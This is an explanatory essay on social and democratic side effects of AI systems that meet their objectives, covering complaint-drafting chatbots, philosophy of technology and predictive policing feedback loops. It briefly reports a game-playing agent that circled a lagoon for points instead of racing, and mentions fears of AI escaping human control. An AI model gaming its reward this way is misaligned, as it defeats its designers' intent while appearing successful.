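# Social and democratic side effects of AI systems that meet their stated objectives

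## What it means for an AI system to succeed and still do harm

An AI system can do what people ask of it and still leave a society worse off. Many people now use chatbots to write to public bodies, for example. A resident with a valid complaint gets a clear, complete letter in a minute. When thousands of others do the same, the office that reads the letters falls behind, and everyone waits longer for an answer.

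Something similar seems to be happening in England. Wiltshire Council, a local authority in the southwest, received 783 formal complaints in 2025–26, 27% more than the year before, and said more residents were using AI to draft their complaints (Eichler, 2026, *Wiltshire Council turns to AI as complaints surge*).

These chatbots run on language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word and can therefore write, summarise and answer questions. Other kinds of AI, such as recommender systems, raise the same worry. A recommender system chooses what each person sees, such as the next video or the top posts in a feed, usually by predicting what that person will click on or watch. It might predict this very well and still make political argument angrier. Engineers usually deal with a harmful machine by repairing it, but repairs do not help much when the machine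 already works.

### Objectives, purposes and side effects

The *stated objective* of a system is the goal that someone specified, trained or bought it to achieve, described narrowly enough to check. For the complaint-writing chatbot, it is roughly to produce a letter that states the user's grievance accurately and in a form the office accepts. The *larger purpose* is the aim that made people want the stated objective achieved. For the resident, that is getting the broken streetlight or the refused benefit put right. A *side effect* is an effect of pursuing the objective that is not part of the objective, such as the growing queue. Side effects can also be welcome, as when a council finds out about a failing contractor sooner because more people complain.

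A system can meet its objective and still fail to serve the purpose behind it. The philosopher Ryan Jenkins gives the example of the car in *Winning the Battle, Losing the War*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine. Cars let people travel farther in less time, but they also encouraged sprawl, because planners could put destinations farther apart, and communities thinned out. Jenkins also considers the case where each drone strike kills fewer civilians than a special forces raid would. If deaths by drone cause more resentment than other deaths, they may turn more civilians into insurgents and prolong the war, and total civilian deaths could rise. Jenkins raises this as a worry and does not claim to have shown that it happens.

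In both examples, the damage appears only when a whole population or an army adopts the practice. One car journey or one strike can look like a plain success, just as a single well-written complaint puts little burden on anyone.

### Three tests

Three questions help to decide whether a harm is of this kind:

1. Did the system meet its stated objective?
2. Did that success cause the harm?
3. Which value suffered, and was it one the system was supposed to serve?

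Whether a system can succeed and still do harm depends largely on how its objective is worded. If the objective is as broad as "improve life in Wiltshire", every harm counts as a failure, so no system could do both. Almost any output would meet an objective as minimal as "produce a letter". It is sensible to settle the wording before looking at the harm, and to make it specific enough that a person could inspect the output and say whether it meets the objective.

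By that standard, the Wiltshire evidence is mixed. The council said that complaints drafted with AI were often much longer and could contain factual errors, misunderstandings of the council's responsibilities, or incorrect legal references. When a letter cites a duty the council does not have, the hours an official spends sorting it out result from the AI's failure. Other AI-aided claims are sound. Inside Housing's *Two residents in their 70s use AI to successfully appeal possession order* reports that two social housing tenants who could not afford lawyers used AI legal software to win an appeal against their housing association. Any time spent on that appeal resulted from the software helping the tenants make a winning case.

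Claiming that an AI system's success caused a harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the system, which is often hard. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 cases in which officials or credible outsiders linked a surge in requests to the public's use of AI. "Agentic" refers to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that use tools such as a web browser and take several steps towards a goal. They include ordinary chatbots that can search the web. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan state that their method cannot establish cause, and requests to some services were already rising before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Witnesses from the ombudsman that handles complaints about Britain's health service and government departments told UK Parliament that AI tools were driving demand, but they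 also named people's trust in public services and the standard of those services, so some of the increase would probably have happened without AI.

Even when an AI system clearly contributed to a harm, the cause may have been the system's defects rather than its success. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish between *harms from misdirected competence*, which come from AI systems that are very good at some set of tasks, and *harms from incompetence*, which come from systems that are bad at them. A rough way to tell which kind a harm is would be to imagine that the system got better at its stated objective. If the harm would shrink, it came from incompetence; if it would stay the same or grow, the system's success is the more likely cause. Complaint letters give a mixed result, because an assistant that stopped inventing legal duties would save officials some work on each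 letter but would probably also persuade more people to write.

The question about values sorts the cases in which the system met its objective and doing so caused the harm. In some cases, the value that suffers is the larger purpose the system was meant to serve, and the result is a *self-defeating success*. Residents wanted good letters in order to get problems fixed, for example, but the flood of good letters means that problems wait longer. In other cases, the system harms something it was never meant to serve. A video recommender that makes elections nastier may still fully serve its owner's purpose, since improving the tone of elections was not part of that purpose.

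The distinction affects who has a reason to act. A buyer whose own purpose suffers will want to change course once they notice. A company whose product harms a bystander may have no such motive unless someone else supplies one. The same harm can also be classified differently depending on whose purpose is considered. The queue is self-defeating for complainants as a group, but for the firm that sells the chatbot it is a harm to other people.

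### Malfunction, misuse and loopholes

Two welfare scandals look similar at first because both governments wrongly demanded money from benefit recipients. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many of them to repay everything they had received. A risk model trained on past cases helped choose which applications officials examined, and it treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. In Australia, the scheme known as Robodebt compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with their tax records. It often spread a person's yearly income evenly across fortnights and billed the person for any apparent overpayment, so people with irregular work received demands for money they did not owe. The government eventually conceded that debts calculated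 this way were unlawful and refunded them, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

The Dutch system and Australia's Robodebt both damaged public trust and ruined lives, but they fail the first test because they got the answers wrong. The Dutch system, meant to find fraud, flagged innocent parents, although officials and a very harsh reading of the law also did much of the damage. Robodebt was meant to find overpayments and found many that did not exist, using arithmetic so simple that it barely counts as AI. Robodebt arguably met its objective for a few years if that objective was to save money, but a debt-recovery system has a right to collect only what people owe. Correct decisions would have prevented most of the harm in Australia and a good part of it in the Netherlands, whereas in the complaints case correct letters add to the queue.

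Misuse can be hard to separate from side effects because both can involve a system that works as intended and still does harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, give the example of deepfakes, realistic but synthetic images, video or audio, which somebody could use for political disruption. Suppose a campaign fakes a recording of an opponent taking a bribe, and voters believe it. The software worked, and the campaign's success caused the harm. But deceiving voters was the purpose of the recording, so the deception is not a side effect.

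Zwetsloot and Dafoe define misuse more broadly, as the unethical use of AI, with malice as only the clearest case. By that definition, a company that keeps running a feed it knows is harmful might be misusing it. This has some merit as a moral judgement, but it blurs a useful distinction, because harm that someone foresees and tolerates usually needs a different remedy from harm that someone is trying to cause. Taking away a propagandist's tools may stop the propaganda, whereas the company needs a reason to build a different feed.

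Other systems exploit loopholes in the objectives their designers wrote. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for the points it scored along the way. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It outscored human players even though its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race.

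The program met its specification, which was the score, but nobody who watched it would have said that it had raced. A resident who reads through her finished complaint, by contrast, finds exactly what she asked for. One way to tell the cases apart is to show the behaviour to whoever set the objective. If that person says "that isn't what I meant", the specification had a loophole. If the person is satisfied and the damage turns up somewhere else, the damage is a side effect of success. Some cases fall between the two, such as a feed that collects clicks with misleading headlines, because clicks are a proxy, a measurable quantity that the designers optimise in place of what people value.

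### Accidents, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote their essay because they thought discussions of AI risk covered only accidents and misuse. In an accident, an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and hits something. In misuse, a person does something unethical with the system. Both descriptions focus on the last step before the harm and on one person or team who should have behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a *structural* perspective, which looks at how a technology changes everyone's situation and incentives.

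Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables meant governments had to decide quickly whether to mobilise, and had to mobilise completely or not at all. On one prominent account, this helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, yet they may have made war more likely.

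On their account, a risk is structural if changing one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. The complaints queue fits this description well. If one resident decides to write her own letter, or not to write at all, the queue is as long as before, and she has only made things harder for herself.

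Structural risk and harmful success overlap a great deal, but not completely. Some structural risks end in systems that fail. Investigators found that the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although early commentary had blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat this as a structural problem of incentives, but the system did not meet its objective. Harmful success can also occur without structural risk. For example, one very large platform might cause a side effect that it could end by itself, by changing how it ranks posts.

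People who work on AI often discuss this as a question of *alignment*, which broadly means that an AI system acts as its designers, its users or people in general want. These groups can want different things. Jha and colleagues separate three uses of the word. Under task reliability, a system is aligned if it does what its developers intend. Under social judiciousness, it is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create or worsen undesirable trends in society. The third use, takeover avoidance, comes from the fear that very capable future systems will pursue goals of their own and escape human control. A recommender that maximises clicks, as its designers wished, is aligned in the first sense but misaligned in the second if it also sets people against each other. Calling such a system "aligned" or "misaligned" tells a listener very little unless the speaker also says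 with whose wishes.

### What a democracy has to lose

A successful system can do harm that isn't political, as when a good recommender makes people lose sleep. But it can also damage things that a democracy cannot easily do without, including self-rule, deliberation and accountability. Self-rule means that the people who live under the laws have a real part in making them, and come to their own views about what the laws should be. Deliberation means that people give, hear and answer reasons in public before they decide together. Accountability means that those who hold power have to explain what they do with it, and that others can correct or remove them.

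Legitimacy is an authority's right to decide for others. It differs from trust, because people can trust a demagogue who has no right to rule and distrust a court that has the right to judge them. An AI system could therefore lower trust in an authority without affecting its legitimacy, or damage its legitimacy while the public remains content.

All of this depends on working institutions, the lasting sets of roles, rules and norms that make up courts, elections, universities or the press. People disagree about how much each part matters. Someone who thinks of democracy mainly as a way to vote out bad governments will worry less about the quality of public argument than someone who thinks a vote without argument is worth little, so the two may disagree about whether the same side effect harmed democracy at all. They agree more about accountability. A complaints office is one of the few ways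 an ordinary resident can hold officials to account between elections, and if the wait becomes long enough, she loses most of the use of it even though she still has her full legal right to complain.

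## Unintended consequences in the sociology and philosophy of technology

People who write to a council about a broken streetlight lengthen the queue without meaning to. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave a general account of such results in 1936, in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. Philosophers and historians of technology later asked whether new tools are especially likely to produce them, and whether it makes sense to blame the tool.

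### Merton's five sources

Merton used *purposive action* to mean action that someone chooses for a reason over some alternative, which excludes reflexes such as sneezing. He thought organisations were a good place to study it because they usually have to state their aims, so an observer can compare the result with the plan. He also warned that people may later change their account of what they intended, like the rider who falls off a horse and says he was simply dismounting.

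Merton gave five reasons why purposive action has consequences that the actor did not foresee, the most obvious of which is ignorance. Around 1930, chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants that would not poison people or catch fire, and nobody knew until the 1970s that these gases could damage the ozone layer. Merton pointed out that some ignorance is reasonable, since finding things out takes time and energy that people also need for other things.

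People can err when they judge the situation, predict what will follow, choose what to do, or do it. Merton thought habit often caused these errors, because people repeat what worked before without checking whether circumstances have changed. A council that has always cleared its backlog of letters with a month of overtime might try the same again when the backlog comes from a permanent rise in letters.

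People may also want an immediate result so badly that they don't consider later ones. Merton called this the "imperious immediacy of interest". A fishing crew that needs this season's income may catch so many cod that too few are left to breed. Basic values can also lead people to disregard consequences when they feel bound to act whatever the result. Merton took his example from the sociologist Max Weber, who argued that some Protestants worked hard and lived frugally as a religious duty. This made them rich, and their wealth then weakened that way of life.

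Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it predicts. Karl Marx predicted that wealth would concentrate and workers would become poorer. Merton suggested that this prediction helped to spread labour organisations, which slowed the process Marx had described.

In all five cases, the actor either fails to foresee the consequences or does not try to. Merton's list omits actors who foresee the harm and go ahead anyway.

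### Harm that people foresee and accept

A consequence is *unintended* if the actor did not aim at it, *unanticipated* if the actor did not foresee it, and *unwanted* if people would rather not have it. When a doctor prescribes chemotherapy expecting the patient's hair to fall out, the hair loss is unintended and unwanted but anticipated. When people took aspirin for headaches, its prevention of some heart attacks was unintended and unanticipated but welcome. Merton warned against assuming that unforeseen consequences are bad.

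In 2015, the political scientist Frank de Zwart argued that later writers had blurred the distinction between "unintended" and "unanticipated", and that Merton had contributed to the confusion. Merton's 1936 article was about unforeseen results, but in his later book *Social Theory and Social Structure* he used the two words as synonyms. By then he was interested in customs with useful effects that nobody intended, such as a rain ceremony that strengthens a group's identity. "Unintended" became the standard word, and readers came to assume that nobody had anticipated an unintended result.

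One of de Zwart's examples is China, where official figures for 2010 showed 118 boys born for every 100 girls. Many researchers call the shortage of girls an unintended consequence of the one-child policy, because couples limited to one child often made sure that it was a son. The shortage was unintended in the sense that the government did not want it, but the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh found that officials had expected it, and that the government kept it out of public debate and stifled research on it.

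De Zwart calls results like this "permitted outcomes". Better forecasts would not necessarily have prevented them, since officials already had the forecast. They may have thought the alternatives were worse or gambled that the harm would stay small. Foresight also matters when a company's feed makes political arguments angrier. If the company did not know this would happen, research might help. If its own tests had shown the effect and it launched the feed anyway to gain viewing time, more research would probably change little, and the company would be more to blame.

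Treating "unintended" and "unanticipated" as synonyms benefits social scientists, who can claim to reveal something policymakers missed, and policymakers, who can present the results of a hard or callous choice as bad luck. *Unintended by Design* finds a similar pattern in technology design, where people use the phrase "unintended consequences" to dismiss ethical and political concerns. *Differentiating Unintended Consequences from Unanticipated Ones* (Singh and Kotasthane, 2017) proposes a modified version of de Zwart's distinction as a policy framework.

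The distinction is harder to apply to a large organisation than to a doctor. A firm with thousands of employees may include one analyst who predicted the harm and ten who predicted other harms that never happened. An accurate memo found years later does not show that the people in charge expected the result. It helps to know who read the memo, how likely they thought the harm was, and whether they changed anything because of it.

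### Mesthene on why good and bad effects arrive together

Merton's reasons apply to any action, including a new tax or a religious duty. Emmanuel Mesthene, a philosopher who directed Harvard University's Program on Technology and Society, gave a reason to expect trouble from new technology in particular, even when it works. Grinnell College's *Evolution of Technology* (2014), a set of course notes, quotes the sequence he described in 1969:

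1. A technical advance gives people a new opportunity to reach some goal.
2. Except in trivial cases, they have to change how they organise themselves to take advantage of it.
3. The change interferes with what the existing arrangements were doing.
4. Other goals, which the old arrangements served, get worse service than before.

Suppose a council introduces an online form for reporting problems. The form is quicker than queuing at the town hall, so most residents switch to it, and the council closes its enquiry desk to save money. But the clerks at the desk had also helped people who could not read their letters, and had noticed when a regular visitor seemed confused or frightened. These tasks were not in any job description, so nobody thought to transfer them. Some residents lose the only official who knew them, even though the form works as intended.

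Mesthene held that technology usually has its good and bad effects "at the same time and in virtue of each other". Jenkins quotes the line in The Philosophers' Magazine and builds his account of predictive policing on it. The claim that the effects occur "in virtue of each other" is much stronger than the claim that they occur together, since most things have some drawback. The stronger claim seems right in the council's case, because closing the desk both saved the money and removed the clerks. The council could keep the desk open but would lose much of the saving.

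In other cases, the harm can be removed without losing much of the benefit. For decades, oil companies added lead to petrol to make engines run smoothly, and the exhaust poisoned people. Governments eventually banned the lead, and people kept driving. If nearly all of a technology's benefit would remain after a harmful side effect was removed, Mesthene's mechanism is probably not the explanation for that harm. He allows for such cases by writing "usually".

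Mesthene did not think societies should refuse to reorganise. He also worried about useful inventions that go unused because institutions fail to adapt to them. He classed most of the harms that troubled people at the time, from pollution to threats to privacy, as negative externalities. These are costs that fall on people outside a transaction, so the people who make the decision have little reason to count them.

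In July 1969, the social scientist John McDermott published an essay called *Technology: The Opiate of the Intellectuals*. McCray (2013), in *Technology*, identifies its target as Mesthene's section of a Harvard report. McDermott attacked the belief, which he called *laissez innover*, that innovation works for the general good if people leave it alone and that more innovation will cure any harm it does. He thought that advanced technology was concentrating power among managers and technical experts. His objection does not refute Mesthene's sequence, but a list of good and bad effects "for society" does not show that one group may get most of the good and another most of the bad.

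### Winner on the politics of artefacts

The political theorist Langdon Winner is mainly concerned with who gains and who loses from technology. His 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* describes two ways in which an artefact, meaning any made thing, can be political.

The design or arrangement of a device sometimes settles a dispute in a community. Winner's best-known example is a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, near New York. Citing a biography of Robert Moses, the official who had them built, Winner wrote that Moses wanted the bridges too low for buses, to keep poor and Black people away from his parks and beaches. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later disputed the story, pointing out that the parkways were closed to buses anyway. Even if the story is true, it is a poor example of a side effect, because keeping people out was the purpose.

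Winner's tomato harvester is a better example of a technology that did harm while meeting its stated objective. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that picked tomatoes in a single pass, and bred tougher tomatoes that could survive it. The machine cut the cost of harvesting, but only large farms could afford one. By Winner's account, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the harvest grew, and about 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the late 1970s. The researchers solved the problem they had set themselves, with growers' interests in mind, and the farmers and workers who lost out had little say in choosing it. Winner did not think anyone had plotted against them.

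In other cases, a technology requires a certain kind of political arrangement, or at least fits well with one. Winner's clearest example is the atomic bomb. A country that keeps such weapons needs a strict chain of command, however democratic it is in other ways, because the alternative is too dangerous. The weaker claim, that a technology suits an arrangement without requiring it, covers more cases but is harder to test. Supporters of solar power, for example, said it suited local democratic control because communities could run small installations themselves, but a large company can also own a solar farm.

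Winner distinguished what happens inside a technical system from what happens around it. He wrote that democracies have to stop the habits of nuclear command from spreading into the rest of public life, which implies that they can. An organisation may need strict control over one machine without becoming strict about everything else.

### Revenge effects and the car

In *Why Things Bite Back* (1996), the historian Edward Tenner used the term *revenge effects* for cases where a technology sets back the purpose it serves. He distinguished these from ordinary side effects. A tomato harvester that ruins small farmers still harvests tomatoes cheaply, so their ruin is a side effect. Chemotherapy has a side effect when it makes a patient bald and a revenge effect when it causes another cancer that is just as deadly. A self-defeating success is a revenge effect of a technology that has met its stated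 objective.

The spread of cars and suburbs shows how an unintended consequence can develop. Suppose a woman lives three miles from her job and walks there in an hour. She buys a car that averages 30 miles an hour, and the trip now takes six minutes. Once most of her neighbours drive too, builders can put houses on cheap land at the edge of town, and employers and shops can move to places that nobody could reach on foot. Ten years later she lives 15 miles from work, which takes half an hour on a clear road. If traffic then halves her speed, her commute takes an hour, as it did when she walked.

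The car has met its stated objective throughout, since even in heavy traffic she moves five times as fast as she walked. Whether she has suffered a revenge effect depends on why she wanted speed. If she wanted to spend less of her day travelling, she has gained nothing and now has a car to pay for, but if she wanted a garden and a wider choice of jobs, she has benefited.

Research on American cities supports parts of this story. The economist Nathaniel Baum-Snow estimated in 2007 that each new highway through a central city reduced the city's population by about 18%. In 2011, Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner found that the distance people drove rose in proportion to the length of interstate highway lanes in a city, so building more lanes was unlikely to relieve congestion. Neither result shows that commuters ended up worse off overall. Showing that would require putting a value on the bigger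 houses and the extra journeys.

The social critic Ivan Illich thought that the car had failed even as a way to save time. He calculated in the 1970s that a typical American man spent more than 1,600 hours a year on his car, including the hours he worked to pay for it, and travelled 7,500 miles. That comes to less than five miles an hour, about the speed of a brisk walk. The calculation is clever but unfair, because it leaves out the benefit of reaching places too far away to walk to. Illich's general idea was *counterproductivity*, which the encyclopedia article *Unintended Consequences* explains as a threshold beyond which technical development creates new problems even as it solves old ones. On that view, the first cars in a town might save time that is then lost as more cars are added.

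A fair judgment of a new technology also needs a baseline, which Crawford (2020) argues should usually be the thing it replaced. For the car, that was the horse. Horses also injured people and covered city streets in manure, so some of the car's faults look smaller by comparison. But Crawford also warns against assuming that people prefer a new technology because they chose it, since industrial change sometimes removes the old option. A resident may buy a car, for example, only because the local shop has closed and the bus has stopped running.

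People who never drive can suffer too, at least from the noise and fumes. Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?* notes that such harms are not fixed automatically and that regulators or courts have to compel a fix.

### Are technologies neutral tools?

It is natural to attribute these changes to people rather than to the car, since planners approved the suburbs, governments paid for the roads, and families chose to move. This reply reflects what philosophers call *instrumentalism*, the view that technologies are neutral tools that people can use for good or bad ends. The view is common among researchers too. Social Science Space (2022) describes a review of 237 articles in which researchers on business and society mostly adopted it, to the reviewers' surprise.

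The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended the neutrality of technology in a 2014 essay whose title begins with the slogan "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". He argues that artefacts do not contain values, because only people can hold them. To Winner's claim that the Long Island bridges have a politics, Pitt replies that inspecting them would reveal only stone and measurements, and that any prejudice belonged to Moses. He adds that many people with different aims contribute to a design, so it is hard to say whose values the finished object would contain. Pittinsky (2025), in *Can a Technology Be Inherently Good or Bad for Society*, likewise holds that a technology's impact depends on how people use it.

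The view that technology is neutral appeals partly because it keeps responsibility with people. If we blame the bridge for racism, perhaps nobody has to answer for it. Pitt is surely right that a bridge has no opinions. Anyone who speaks of an artefact's politics should be able to say instead who decided what and who was affected, which is easy to do for Winner's harvester.

But Mesthene and Tenner need to claim only that a tool makes some things easier than others and that people and institutions adjust, not that artefacts contain values. A bridge with ten feet of clearance stops a twelve-foot-high bus, whatever its builder intended. Defenders of neutrality therefore have to concede that an artefact can predictably affect a population in ways no user intends. They also have to concede that good use is not enough to prevent harm, since the shop in the suburb can close even if every driver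 there is careful and polite.

### Do these theories make technology destiny?

Other critics think Mesthene and his successors attribute too much power to technology. *Technological determinism* is the view that technology develops according to its own logic and that society has to follow. Few scholars hold it in pure form. Clemson University's *Theories and Concepts of STS*, a textbook on science, technology and society, says that technology and society clearly influence each other and that the debate is about which has more influence.

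Mesthene's account is open to this charge. A review of his book in The New York Review of Books noted that he did not claim to have a theory of how societies are structured or why they change, and that he described technology's effects on religion but not religion's effects on technology. In his defence, people do the reorganising in his sequence, and they sometimes refuse to. But he said little about why they choose one new arrangement over another.

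The history of the car suggests that people and governments have real choices about how a technology affects them. Ronald Kline and Trevor Pinch described in 1996 how American farmers in the early twentieth century jacked up their cars and used the engines to run washing machines and saws, a use the manufacturers had not planned. Governments had even more influence. American suburbs grew with the help of federal highway money, government-backed mortgages, and zoning rules that kept shops away from houses. Most Dutch households also own a car, but Dutch towns stayed fairly compact, and people there make about a quarter of their trips by bicycle. This evidence fits a position Barbour describes in *Views of Technology*, that a technology's effects vary with the social setting in which people design and use it.

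Anyone who explains a harm by Mesthene's mechanism should therefore concede that the same tool might have done less damage under different rules. A recommender system, like a car, may have an effect in one country that it does not have in another. Critics of determinism should in turn concede Winner's observation that people have the most freedom when they first adopt a technology, before they have spent the money and formed the habits. The technology scholar David Collingridge saw a dilemma here, because that is also when people know least about the technology's effects. Planners in 1950 could have built a different suburb, but someone who lives there now, five miles from the nearest shop and with no bus, needs a car.

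## Accurate predictions, public trust and legitimacy

Predictive policing uses software to forecast crime. Place-based systems forecast where and when crimes are likely, so that police can send patrols there. Person-based systems identify people who seem likely to commit crimes or become victims of them. Critics usually object that the software is biased against minorities or that it does not work. Ryan Jenkins asked what might be wrong with it even if it did work.

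### Jenkins's argument

Writing in The Philosophers' Magazine, Jenkins supposes that the predictions are accurate and no more biased than other ways of policing. The stated objective of the system is to predict when and where crimes will happen. Its larger purpose is to convict people who commit crimes and to deter others. He then argues roughly as follows:

1. Convicting criminals takes more than patrols in the right place. Police also need residents to report crimes and pass on tips, witnesses to testify, and juries to convict.
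2. People do these things less readily when they distrust the police.
3. Police lose more trust when they act on an algorithm's predictions than when they act on human judgement.
4. A long-running policy of predictive policing could therefore lose more through lack of cooperation than it gains through better patrols, and leave the state worse at fighting crime.

A juror might doubt the case against a burglar, for example, if police searched his van only because software had flagged him. Jenkins expects the loss to fall hardest on minority neighbourhoods, where he thinks distrust of algorithms is deepest. His argument doesn't depend on whether the distrust is justified, because mistaken distrust also keeps witnesses from coming forward.

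His worry about drone strikes has the same form. In both cases he follows Mesthene in tracing the good and bad effects to one source, the algorithm.

The fourth step depends on whether the loss of tips leads to more crime than the patrols prevent. Suppose better patrols prevent 50 burglaries a year in a town, but police catch ten fewer burglars because they receive fewer tips. Leaving deterrence aside, the policy backfires only if those ten burglars commit, on average, more than five burglaries each that an arrest would have prevented. Jenkins claims only that predictive policing could backfire in this way.

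### How accurate were the predictions?

The best-known place-based program was PredPol, later renamed Geolitica. It used a model from the study of earthquakes, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula for the crime rate in an area at time t:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

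Here μ is the area's usual crime rate. Each past incident, at time tᵢ, raises the expected rate by an amount that fades at rate ω, and θ is the average number of further crimes one incident leads to. If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary raises the expected rate by 0.02 burglaries a day at first, and by about half as much a week later.

George Mohler and colleagues tested this model in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, in a study published in 2015. The program correctly predicted more crimes than police analysts did. In Los Angeles, crime also fell modestly when patrols followed the program, but not detectably when they followed the analysts. Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol and so had an interest in the result, but the team assigned the forecasts at random.

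The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports much worse results. Its journalists checked 23,631 of the company's 2018 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, all for places police had not patrolled. Fewer than 100, under half a percent, matched a crime of the predicted type that was later reported. According to Al-Sibai's *Minority Report*, Plainfield's was the only one of 38 police departments willing to provide data, so it may not be typical.

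These results can both be right, because Mohler's team tested whether the program beat the analysts and The Markup measured how often its predictions were correct. Suppose burglaries occur on one shift in 1,000 in a small area picked at random, and on four shifts in 1,000 in an area picked by the program. The program is right four times as often as chance, but officers who follow it find nothing on 996 visits out of 1,000. Such a program meets the objective of choosing better places to patrol, but not the objective of predicting where the next crime will be.

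Both results concern software from the 2010s and are limited evidence about newer systems. Predictive software should also be compared with a simpler baseline, since police can send extra patrols to places with a lot of past crime without elaborate software. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, a review from July 2026, finds strong evidence for this practice, known as hot spots policing, but mixed evidence for other predictive methods.

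### Patrols that confirm their own records

Jenkins can assume that the predictions are accurate, but a police department has to check, and its own records may be misleading. Upturn's *Stuck in a Pattern* (2016) points out that crime statistics partly record what the police did. NACDL's *Garbage In, Gospel Out* reports that the Hagerstown police cancelled their prediction service after a study found that crimes reported at a police station were skewing the forecasts.

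A feedback loop can make the problem last. Suppose two neighbourhoods, North and South, have the same amount of drug dealing, and half the patrols in each find an incident. The records show 60 past incidents in North and 40 in South, so the police department sends 60 patrols to North and 40 to South. They find 30 incidents in North and 20 in South. The records now show 90 and 60, so the department splits the next hundred patrols 60 to 40 again. The imbalance never goes away, and each month's new figures seem to confirm that North has more dealing.

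Ensign and colleagues modelled a random version of this process as an urn of coloured balls, where each ball stands for a recorded incident in one of two areas and its colour shows which area. Each day, a ball drawn at random decides where the officer goes. The ball goes back in the urn, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added. When the two areas have equal crime, the long-run split of patrols depends only on the starting numbers and luck. When one area has even slightly more crime, it eventually gets every patrol. This happens even if an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, where a proportional split would send only about 52% of patrols to the second area.

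This can take a very long time. Ignoring chance, if each area starts with 100 records, the same model sends only about 69% of patrols to the second area after a million recorded incidents. A program that discards old records, as PredPol did, can drift much faster because each new incident counts for more.

Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations using police records and drug-use estimates for Oakland, California, compiled by Kristian Lum and William Isaac in 2016. One area had 609 recorded incidents and another had seven, although estimated drug use in the second area was nearly two-thirds as high. Allocating patrols in proportion to estimated drug use would have sent 61% of them to the first area, but the simulated system learned to send all of them there. The simulations do not show that any real police force behaved this way.

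Residents' reports weaken the loop because they include crimes in places where no officer has gone. Ensign and colleagues' formula for this case gives the busier of the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents about 60% of patrols when reports and police discoveries count equally, compared with a correct share of 57%. The loop is therefore a serious problem for drug offences, which police mostly discover themselves, and probably a small one for car theft, which owners usually report. But if residents stop reporting crimes because they distrust the police, as Jenkins fears, the records will depend more on patrols and the loop will get stronger.

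Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the data as a remedy. If police spend 90% of their time in one area, the program discards 90% of the incidents found there and 10% of those found in the other. In the simulations, this brought the patrols close to the correct shares. The method relies on officers finding crime at a rate that matches the true rate, which the researchers admit is doubtful.

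A system caught in this loop fails its stated objective, so its harm is not a side effect of success. But a department that looked only at its own records could easily think the system was succeeding.

### Does algorithmic policing lower trust?

Jenkins admits that there was no direct evidence that predictive policing creates hostility between police and residents. He relies on 2018 survey figures from the Pew Research Center, which found that 58% of Americans thought algorithms would always reflect some human bias. It found that 56% considered it unacceptable to use risk scores, which estimate how likely someone is to reoffend, in decisions such as parole. Among Black respondents, 61% thought the scores were unfair. But a parole decision can keep someone in prison, whereas a crime forecast may only change where police patrol, so someone who objects to risk scores in parole decisions could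 still accept crime forecasts.

Disapproving of something in a survey is also different from refusing to help the police. *Public confidence in the police*, a 2025 article about Britain, defines confidence as a judgement about whether the police deserve trust, and trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to them, for example by phoning to report a crime. Jenkins's argument depends on people losing trust in this sense.

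People seem to cooperate less with the police after a great shock to their trust. Ang, Bencsik and Bruhn (2024), in *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-profile Acts of Police Violence*, found that after a police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020, gunshots rose sharply in thirteen large American cities while 911 calls fell. Mistrust of the police also made crime victims less likely to go to them. This supports Jenkins's second step, but a murder on video is a far bigger shock than a new way of planning patrols.

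The closest test of his third step is a British experiment, *Artificial fairness?* (Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues, 2021), in which 642 people read a short story about a police decision. In some versions, an inspector sent extra officers to a crime hotspot, and in others a sergeant stopped and searched someone. The inspector or sergeant relied on either experience or an algorithm, and the decision either worked or did not.

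Readers trusted the hotspot decision about 0.6 points less when it came from an algorithm, a large gap given that the standard deviation of their answers was about 0.8. In the stop-and-search story, the algorithm made almost no difference to trust. Hobson and colleagues suggest that the British public may already worry about human bias in these searches.

This is close to the evidence Jenkins needs, since place-based systems direct hotspot patrols. Good results did not remove the distrust either. An algorithm that cut crime by 16% scored slightly lower than an inspector whose own judgement had not reduced it, though the difference could be due to chance. But people who had read about an algorithm were then slightly more supportive of police algorithms in general, especially if the one they read about had succeeded. If familiarity has the same effect outside an experiment, distrust might be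 worst when a system is new and fade as people get used to it, whereas Jenkins expects the harm to build up.

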